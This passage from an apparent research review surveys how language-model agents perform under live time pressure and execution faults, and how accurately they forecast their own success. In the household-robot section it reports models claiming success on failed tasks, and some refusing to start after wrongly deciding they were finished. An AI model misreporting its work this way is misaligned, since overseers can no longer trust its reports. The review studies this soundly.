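Asking a model to reason harder can make it perform worse in real time. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions while the agents were thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per trip, and collisions during the agents' own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. Similarly, in *LOLPlay* (2026), a test in the game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 25.0% of tasks at low effort, taking 7.5 seconds per response, but on only 16.7% at high effort, taking 16.7 seconds.

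The best amount of thinking also changes from moment to moment. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to choose a planning time before each decision, from one to four frames in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. While the planner searched for a good move, a fast policy controlled the game. In Pac-Man, the network learned to react at once when a ghost was close and to plan longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on nearly empty boards and planned longer on crowded ones.

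This flexible system beat every fixed planning time in five games. The largest gain was in Tetris, where it scored 45.6 against 27.6 for the best fixed time. Picking the planning time at random did worse than any fixed time, so the gain came from matching the time to the situation. The planner was a search program with a perfect simulator of the game and a known running time for each search budget, whereas a language model reasons without either.

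### Moving the slow thinking out of the game

Pan and colleagues kept the fast model in charge during play and used the slow one between games. Their method, Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), has GPT-6.1-sol as the teacher and Jev as the student. Each round works as follows:

1. The student plays ten practice tasks live. The system records what it saw, what it did and how late each action was.
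2. The teacher studies the failures and returns to saved moments in those games. With the game paused or slowed, it tries other actions to find out what would have worked.
3. The teacher drafts written guidance. One rule for Mario is to release the jump button before starting another jump.
4. The student tries the draft at its normal speed, and the teacher revises it.
5. The new guidance replaces the old only if it gives a higher average score on ten separate validation tasks.

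The student's weights never change, and it doesn't consult the teacher during scored games. After two rounds, Jev's average live score on the held-out test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. That is still below the 28.3 it scored without guidance when the games paused.

Practice by the teacher and practice by the student both seem to matter. After one round, guidance based only on records of the failures gave an average score of 13.08, slightly below the starting score. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The student's practice can reveal when a correction that works in a paused game is too slow or too hard to time in a live one. However, the versions did not all get the same amount of practice, which may explain part of the difference.

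The guidance also helped three other models without any changes. StartLux 4B improved most, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of its gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in Tetris and Temple. All these tests used games that the guidance was written for. The teacher must also be able to return to saved states, which is rarely possible with a physical robot or a live market.

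### Training a model against the clock

Schneider and colleagues trained a model to decide for itself when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and two games, Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. As in Wen and colleagues' tests, the clock ran on tokens. They combined three techniques:

- *Real-time data.* The model trains on games that continue while it reasons, so it experiences the cost of a late answer.
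- *Separating observation from action.* In ordinary training, the model gets a new observation only after it acts. Here, each new state enters its context while it is still reasoning, so it can change its mind.
- *A gradual increase in speed.* Training starts with 1,600 tokens between moves. To reach 50 tokens by the end, the interval shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

They tested how much each technique contributed in Snake by adding them one at a time to an agent trained synchronously. The table shows the reward, out of a maximum of 1, for different numbers of tokens between moves.

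| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 100 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time data | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + separate observation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Real-time data gave the largest overall gain. Separate observation helped most at the slowest of the three speeds, and the gradual speed-up helped most at the faster ones. On the new task at the highest speed, real-time data accounted for nearly all the improvement.

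In both games, the synchronously trained agent lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. To see why, the researchers divided failures in a new Frogger task into two kinds. A *logic error* is a bad action given the current state, such as stepping in front of a visible car. A *real-time error* is a failure through inaction, such as being hit while still reasoning.

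At 50 tokens, every game the synchronous agent played ended in a real-time error, though it made no logic errors. A second agent, which was cut off so that it acted within each interval, made no real-time errors, but 76% of its games ended in logic errors. The agent with all three techniques won 69% of its games, compared with 24% for the cut-off agent and none for the synchronous agent.

It is unclear how far this result extends beyond small models and simple games. The gradual speed-up also requires controlling how fast the environment runs, which isn't possible in physical tasks.

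### Forecasts under a live clock

These experiments compare how well agents perform under different clocks, and they show that paused tests often overstate live performance. Relying on a paused test can therefore mislead someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. The researchers did not ask the agents for forecasts, so the experiments don't show whether agents forecast badly. No published study appears to have asked a language-model agent for its chance of success and then run it against a live clock.

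It is hard to guess what such a study would find. An agent that checked only the logic of its decisions would have missed every failure of the synchronous Frogger agent at the highest speed. But agents may adjust if they know that time passes while they think. In Xu and colleagues' city, the share of four-metre moves fell from 33% to 15% when the prompt told agents that the world would keep moving while they thought, although the prompt also encouraged shorter moves. Agents also tend to overestimate their own running time, by average factors of 1.3 to 3 in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, and this could make their live forecasts too pessimistic.

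*Learning to Wait* (2025) asked agents to forecast how long slow commands would take, but not whether a plan would succeed. The closest evidence on forecasting success comes from robotics, where the forecaster was a small trained network. Omidi, Leva and Vaughan (2026), in *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing*, studied a robot arm that catches moving objects. A puck sliding at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so a catch that is possible when the puck is observed may be impossible by the time the arm starts to move.

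Let $G(z, \tau)$ be the chance of success if the arm starts a given movement $\tau$ seconds after observing state $z$. A forecaster that ignores delay reports $G(z, 0)$. If the robot doesn't affect the object while waiting, and $z$ contains everything relevant to what happens next, then

$$G(z, \tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G(z_{t+\tau}, 0) \mid z_t = z\,\bigr].$$

The chance of success after a delay is the average chance over all the states the world might be in by then. Predicting only the average state can give the wrong answer. Suppose a gripper can catch a ball within 1 centimetre of its target, and the ball is equally likely to be 2 centimetres to the left or right of that target. The ball's average position is exactly on target, so an agent that considered only that position would predict success, but the gripper would always miss.

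Omidi and colleagues used simulation to compare a forecaster trained only on immediate starts with one that received the delay as an input. For delayed starts, the first had an expected calibration error of 0.239 and the second had an error of 0.009. Pausing the world during the delay overstated success by up to 23 percentage points.

They then had a real arm try to catch a rolling ball after a delay of 0.2 seconds. On 35 attempts that the forecaster that ignored the delay had rated at least 80% likely to succeed, its average forecast was 99%, but only 63% succeeded, a gap of 36 points. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 46% to 77% for the success rate, and selecting attempts with high forecasts may have made the gap larger than it would be across all attempts. The forecaster that accounted for the delay predicted 56%. A forecast based on the physics of the rolling ball was also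 well calibrated, so when motion is this predictable, allowing for the delay may not require a specially trained model.

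## Execution errors and forecasts that leave them out

Execution noise, such as a slipping grip, a misread object or a garbled command, can make a sound plan fail, just as delay can. A best-case estimate leaves this noise out. Researchers sometimes add such errors to a task on purpose and count how often agents still succeed. Most of these tests, like the delay experiments, don't include a forecast, but their results indicate how wrong a forecast that assumes no errors would be.

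### A game with unreliable observations and moves

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five language models play a game on a square grid. The player has to collect three keys and open a door before running out of steps. Four kinds of difficulty operate at once:

- *Partial observability.* The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, and some cells stay hidden until it spends energy to reveal them.
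- *Noisy signals.* The chance of misreading a cell is up to 20%, and up to 10% of moves fail.
- *A changing environment.* Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another place every 50 steps.
- *A changing agent.* Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities drift. For example, its moves may fail more often or its sensing may cost more.

The table shows the share of games that each model won, out of 50 per grid size.

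| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games at any size. With 50 games, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. It is also unclear how many losses the noise caused, because the main test was not repeated under matching conditions without the difficulties. Some losses were probably due to luck, since the map starts with only two of the three keys and the third has to come from a hidden cell or from a special tile that produces a key at most half the time.

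Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested some of the difficulties one at a time. Moderate observation noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. They suggest that disruption can help an agent explore. But they ran only five games per setting, so chance could produce differences this large. An agent with a constant 60% chance of winning would win two or fewer of five games 32% of the time, and four or more 34% of the time.

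### Injected faults in a robot task

Comparing a language model with another kind of planner can help separate bad planning from bad luck. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) tested two planners on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and place it in a target zone. One was Llama-3, an open language model, and the other was a script that read the block's exact position and followed fixed waypoints. Each planner made 75 runs, and each run by the model was paired with a script run that had the same starting positions, faults and random seed.

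| Condition | Runs per planner | Llama-3 successes | Script successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated sensor reading | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Target moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated reading and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| *Total so far* | *60* | *33* | *33* |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 0 | 15 |

In the first 60 pairs of runs, Llama-3 and the script either both succeeded or both failed, and the grip slipped in the same runs for both. This is evidence against the idea that language models plan badly whenever conditions are noisy, because Llama-3 should then have failed in some runs that the script completed. Without the script for comparison, Llama-3's 27 failures could have looked like poor planning.

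The two planners differed only when Joy damaged the plan itself, by deleting parts of Llama-3's text or cutting it short. A checking program rejected the damaged plan and ended the run. The script doesn't write its plan as text, so this fault could not affect it. The 15–0 result therefore shows a fragile connection between the model and the robot. An agent that could see the rejection and resend the plan might have recovered.

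Few of the 60 matched runs could have exposed a weakness in planning under noise. Ten runs had no fault. The outdated readings misplaced the block by only 2.5 centimetres, an error the gripper could tolerate, and no planner could have reached the targets that were out of range. In the remaining 20 runs, the planner had to commit to a plan at the start and had no routine for picking up a dropped block, so the outcome depended on whether the grip held. Llama-3 also ran with its randomness switched off, so its runs varied less than their number would lead one to expect. *Alpha* is good evidence that a failure under noise need not be the language model's fault. But it covers one simple task and one older model, and it doesn't test recovery from errors, where a weakness would be most likely to appear.

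The results also show that a forecast based on fault-free runs can be misleading. Llama-3 succeeded in all ten fault-free runs but in only six of the 15 with a slipping grip. A good forecast would have required the rate of slipping, which a closer reading of the plan would not have revealed.

### Believed and actual success in a household robot

In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), four language models controlled a simulated robot through commands such as "move to" and "grab". One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. The other was to swap the mug and the cube, which required a temporary place for one of them because the robot could hold only one object. After each attempt, the model reported whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared the report with the state of the simulation.

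| Model | Success at putting away | Success at swapping | Reports on its own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 | 100% of 16 | Had no failures to misjudge |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 | Claimed success every time |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 | Claimed success after some failures |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 | 44.4% of 81 | Claimed success after some failures |

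DeepSeek's overconfidence gap on the swapping task was 24.5 percentage points. Its reports also had no discrimination, since they were the same for successes and failures. GPT-4.1 failed more often but reported at least some of its failures, so its gap must have been smaller than its 55.6% failure rate. Claude's perfect record is little evidence of its judgement, because it never had a failure to report. In some of the other models' failures, the model concluded that it had already finished the task and refused to start.

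Noise can't explain these errors, because the simulation had no sensor noise or latency, and the robot's commands returned messages when they failed. The models were also judging finished work, which should be easier than forecasting. But the result may not apply to today's best models. All four models tested are from 2025, and the researchers ran heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which can make a model less accurate.

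False reports can also distort later forecasts. Each report went into a memory that the agent could search before its next attempt. If DeepSeek had used this record to estimate its chance of swapping two objects, it would have found only successes, although about one attempt in four had failed. Reference-class forecasting works only if someone has checked the recorded outcomes.

### Prediction models that have seen few failures

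A lack of failures in the training data may be one cause of optimism. Some agents check a plan with a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action, often as a short video in robotics. Researchers usually train these models on recordings of successful work, since failures are rare and many datasets leave them out.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) suggests that such a model learns what usually happens in a scene and gives too little weight to the action. Suppose 95% of the training videos of a robot lifting a cup end in success, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. If a weak grip divides the model's odds by five, they are still 3.8 to 1. The model would then predict success 79% of the time, even if the robot always drops the cup with that grip.

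To test for this bias, the researchers took actions that should succeed and altered them so they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then measured *failure preservation*, the share of these altered actions for which the world model predicted a failure. Automated judges scored the videos, and in tests on separate samples they agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

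Failure preservation ranged from 12.8% to 87.2% across twelve versions of video models. Nine of the twelve predicted success for more than half of the actions that should have failed. Larger models were not reliably better. In the DreamDojo family, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 48.7% and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8%.

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from further training on mostly successful robot data. After this training, the smaller DreamDojo model showed the task completed for 92% of normal actions, up from 14%, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger model improved almost as much on normal actions, and its failure preservation stayed at 12.8%. The smaller model's drop is also hard to interpret, because a model that rarely shows success will predict some failures correctly by accident. The original 48.7% may therefore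 have overstated its ability to distinguish actions that fail.

*MiraBench* therefore gives strong evidence that many robotic video models predict too many successes, but only moderate evidence that one-sided data are the cause. A better test would be to train the same model on data with and without failures. The evidence that these overly optimistic predictions affect language-model agents is weaker still, except where an agent relies on such a video model to check its plans.

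Self-driving cars have a similar data problem, because recordings of competent drivers contain few crashes. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add the missing failures by letting partly trained drivers make mistakes and crash in simulation. An expert driving program then labels what the car should have done at each moment. The world model can then learn what leads to a collision without real crashes.

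### A general lean towards good outcomes

Language models might also overrate good outcomes in general. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested this with 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and businesses. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure of bias, in percentage points, is

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr).$$

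Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive (optimistic) skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative (pessimistic) skews of −5.1 and −7.7.

But skew doesn't measure optimism in the ordinary sense. The formula simplifies to $P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the result. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure gets an "optimistic" skew of 10 points, despite expecting failure. Another who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails has no skew, even if they want heads.

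The skew measures how much the wording of a question changes a model's estimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of 57.3% when asked about the chance of success and 55.8% when asked about the chance of failure. The second answer implies a 44.2% chance of success, 13.1 points lower than the first. This matters for feasibility estimates because people usually ask whether a plan will succeed, and for most of these models that wording gives a higher estimate of success than asking whether it will fail.

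When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, only about a third of its skew. When the scenario stated the true success rate, all the models repeated it and the skew disappeared, but this doesn't show that they can work out the rate themselves.

The wording effect also depends on the type of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model would recommend taking an action and, separately, not taking it. For six models, the two ratings added up to less than 100, which reversed the skew.

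*OptimismBench* is fairly good evidence that wording can push estimates up, but weak evidence that models generally expect good outcomes too often. The scenarios had no known outcomes, so even the higher estimates might have been correct. They also concerned other people's projects, and a model might judge its own plans differently.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent whose estimates are correct on average can end up with an optimistic forecast if it compares several plans and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The optimizer's curse* that an option is more likely to rank first when the error in its estimate is in its favour, so the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high.

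Suppose an agent drafts ten plans, and each has a true 50% chance of success. The agent estimates each chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages

$$50 + 1.54 \times 10 = 65.4\%.$$

The agent would pick that plan and report a chance of about 65%, but the plan would work only half the time. Comparing more plans makes the problem worse, as does a larger error:

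| Plans compared | Average top estimate, 5-point error | Average top estimate, 10-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 58% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 75% |

The row for three plans follows Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*. When three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

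If some plans are better than others, choosing the highest estimate is still useful. Suppose the plans' true chances also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top estimate of ten now averages 71.8%, and the chosen plan succeeds 60.9% of the time, which is about 11 points better than the average plan but 11 points below the forecast. In a correction to some of the numbers in their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Luck then has less influence on which option is chosen.

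Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average. If true chances have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and estimates have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \mu).$$

In the last example, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, so the adjustment halves the distance from the average and turns 71.8% into the correct 60.9%. If all ten plans have the same true chance, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate becomes 50%. The agent needs a record of checked outcomes to know $\tau$ and $\sigma$.

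An agent's errors on different plans are unlikely to be fully independent. If it fails to account for a slow server, it will overrate every plan that uses that server. Such a shared error doesn't help one plan beat another, so it doesn't add to the optimizer's curse. It still makes the final forecast too high. In the original ten-plan example, if shared errors account for three-quarters of the variance, choosing the top plan adds 7.7 points instead of 15.4.

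The size of the error can also vary between plans. Qu and colleagues point out that a driving planner tends to choose manoeuvres that its world model overrates, and the model is least reliable for those that are rare in its training data. Suppose ten plans are equally good, but the error is 20 points for one unfamiliar plan and 5 points for the others. The unfamiliar plan will have the highest estimate about 36% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick it 10% of the time.

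The same problem arises when language-model agents improve a prompt or program by trying many versions. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) notes that the version that scores best on a sample of tasks may have done so by luck, so it can do worse on new tasks.

The optimizer's curse has the firmest theoretical basis of the three explanations because it follows mathematically when errors are independent. However, it applies only when an agent compares several plans, and none of these works measured how much it inflates real agents' forecasts.

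### Using forecasts to choose a plan

Inflated forecasts could still be useful if they identified the best plan. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' forecasts do this in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Replaying a saved game let the researchers compare several plans from the same starting point.

An agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next controlled one civilization. In each of 36 game worlds, it wrote an original plan, revised it alone, and made four more revisions, each with advice from a different model. The advisers were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and another copy of Flash-Next. Each adviser then forecast the results of all six plans without being told which models had helped write them. The agent then carried out each plan four times, for 20 turns each time.

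Choosing the plan with the best forecast gave no clear gain for any of the four advisers, as every 95% interval for the gain included zero. Choosing by trial runs worked better. The researchers picked the plan with the highest average score in two of the runs and judged it on the other two, then repeated this with the pairs swapped. The chosen plans scored 2.44 points more than a random choice from the same six, with an interval from 1.29 to 3.78. Judging a plan on runs not used to select it avoids the optimizer's curse.

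Some plans were therefore better than others, but the forecasts did not reliably identify the better ones. The test used only 36 worlds, so it could have missed a small benefit.

A separate test suggests why forecasts are a poor way to compare plans. Choosing between two plans requires predicting how a change in action will change the result. Li and colleagues altered saved games, for example by destroying a city or adding money, and asked eleven models to forecast the effect. Ten of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance in the main setting. But all eleven misjudged its size so badly that assuming no effect would have given a smaller total error. Even when the models got the direction right, they overestimated the effect by more than a factor of two in 17% to 35% of predictions, depending on the model.

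The advisers were sometimes more useful for improving a plan than for forecasting its result. In one game, a calculator gave the agent a 100% chance of losing each of two undefended cities if an enemy attacked. The agent misread this as a certain loss and decided to give up both cities. Opus pointed out the mistake and recommended more defenders. The revised plan scored 124 on average, compared with 102 for the original. But Opus had been much too optimistic about the original plan. It had forecast a score of 155, with a 90% chance of at least 132, and the plan's four runs scored between 83 and 111.

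In another game, the forecast was too pessimistic. Sol predicted a score of 168 for the original plan, but the plan averaged 179.5. Sol also recommended higher taxes and stronger defences, although it put the chance of losing a city at only 7%. The agent followed this advice and scored 8 points less, and no city fell under either plan. Li and colleagues picked both games afterwards as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. Across all 36 worlds, advice from Sol and Opus raised the average score by 1.40 and 1.28 points compared with the agent's own revision, but the intervals for both gains included zero.

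## How well agents predict their own success

Programming tasks are convenient for checking agents' forecasts because a repair to a program either passes a set of tests or fails them. Researchers ask an agent to estimate its chance of success without showing it the tests, then compare the estimate with the result. The main studies added no delays or faults to the tasks, so the agents' errors come mostly from misjudging the work. If an agent made the same errors in a slower or noisier setting and also assumed the best case, its forecasts would be less accurate.

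### What the agent can see

An agent that forecasts before it starts may have little information. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models only the text of each task, asked five times for the probability of success and averaged the answers. Kaddour and colleagues also let agents read the project's code and version history, but not run or change anything. An agent that could try a solution might judge its own attempt instead of the task's difficulty.

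A model that reasons before predicting whether it will succeed at a short task can solve the task first, then judge its solution instead of making a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for their short tasks.

During the work, the agent can also see what it has tried and how the tools responded. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for a new forecast after every tool call. Kaddour and colleagues instead showed a second agent the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Someone monitoring a live run couldn't use those checkpoints, because the total number of steps isn't known until the run ends.

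After an agent finished its patch, Kaddour and colleagues showed a second agent the code with the patch applied. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests. It used the same model as the first agent but did not share its memory of writing the patch, so the study measures how well a model judges the work of another copy of itself.

### Three models and 100 repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The average task required changing 107 lines across about four files. The table gives each model's mean forecast, with its AUROC in brackets.

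| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After execution | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After execution, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
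| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

After execution, the overconfidence gaps were 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 tasks. A team that relied on ordinary reviews and accepted every patch with a forecast of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed patches.

The evidence on discrimination is much less precise, and the agents may have had a modest ability to tell good patches from bad ones or no ability at all. No AUROC in the table is above 0.64, and the 95% intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Before execution, the interval was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. After execution, Claude's was 0.42 to 0.67.

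All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before execution than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. The differences were between 0.02 and 0.09, and none was statistically significant. If each model were equally likely to do better at either point, all three would differ in the same direction about one time in four.

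Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Before trying to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, one agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not find the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking several models did not make the forecasts reliable either. Before execution, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

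Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of passing and Gemini's patches 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both differences may be partly justified, since GPT's patches passed more often in the main test.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded success. It suggests another explanation, which is that agents have a reason to defend actions they have committed to. This may add to the problem, but it can't be the whole cause, because agents are also overconfident before they act.

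### Asking for bugs, or rescaling the answer

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a reviewer estimated whether a patch was correct. Prompting the reviewer to find problems before giving an estimate lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The bug-finding prompt sometimes exposed a real flaw. One failed patch to a library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program fetched. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct, but the bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output and gave it 25%.

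Lowering forecasts makes them more informative only if they fall further for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed. The prompt made GPT more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike, which helped calibration only because the original forecasts were too high.

A simple statistical correction can do that job better. *Platt scaling* takes a set of past forecasts with known outcomes and fits a curve that turns each forecast $s$ into a new one:

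$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set how steeply the new forecasts rise and how high they are overall. This rescaling cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without changing the order of its forecasts. The bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast from 73% to 61%, which was still 26 points too high, because the prompt did not specify how far to lower the forecasts. Platt scaling uses the actual outcomes, so it can remove the whole gap. The prompt also did not improve the order of GPT's forecasts, so it had no advantage to offset the remaining gap.

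The corrected forecasts would not be very useful for choosing between patches, because nearly all of them would be similarly low. If GPT's original scores were roughly normally distributed, with an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, about two-thirds of the corrected forecasts would fall between 28% and 42%.

The correction also depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. If GPT were given easier tasks and succeeded 70% of the time, its original forecasts would be about right and the corrected ones far too low. Testing the curve on the tasks used to fit it can also make the remaining error look smaller than it would be on new tasks.

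For Gemini and Claude, the bug-finding prompt may have added information about which patches would fail. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Rescaling can't reproduce this, because it gives two patches with the same forecast the same new forecast. But the difference was not statistically significant for either model ($p$ = 0.18 and 0.09). Where the prompt does help, a user could apply it first and then rescale the resulting forecasts.

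### Accepting and declining contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, then had it try the task separately. In the prompt, they warned that a failure after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones.

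More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The researchers then made the forecasts matter. They offered each model nine contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so a contract with success probability $p$ had an expected profit of

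$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

To maximize average profit, a model should accept whenever $p$ was above 50%. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat accepted failures as a sign of overconfidence. Each model went through 512 such sequences.

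GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became pickier and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth contract. This raised its profit, although its ability to rank the tasks did not improve.

A model whose ranking of contracts is better than chance can earn more by accepting fewer of them, without ranking them any better. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, and that the half of the contracts the model rates highest succeed 70% of the time, and the other half 30%. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the top half, it earns an average of 40 cents on each of those, or 20 cents per contract offered.

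Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits substantially. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so models with greater general ability did not always learn more from failure. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Acceptance rates fell further than forecasts because the models were risk-averse and declined some contracts they expected to be slightly profitable.

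The models made close to rational decisions given their forecasts. They lost money because the forecasts were too high, so more accurate forecasts alone would probably have improved their decisions.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about learning. The standard contracts used only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, which may make solvable tasks easier to tell from unsolvable ones than in ordinary work. A model also learned the outcome only when it accepted a contract, so if it became too cautious, it would get no evidence that it could have solved the tasks it turned down.

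### Confidence during a run

An agent's forecasts might improve during a task as it sees how its plan is going. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using five OpenAI and five Claude configurations. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the problem with the calls it had left. They told the agents in the prompt that accurate forecasts mattered more than success at the task.

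All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and this improvement disappeared. Reasoning models, including o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than models without reasoning.

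Only four of the ten agents separated successes from failures significantly better in their final forecast, made after submission, than in their first: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence instead fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. By the last checkpoint, Claude's average forecast was 17%, ten points below its actual success rate. But the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so falling confidence was a poor guide to which runs would fail. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

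The studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer and asked it to look for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The question clearly matters, because when another copy of Claude reviewed only the finished patches, without seeing the false starts behind them, its confidence in them averaged 61%.

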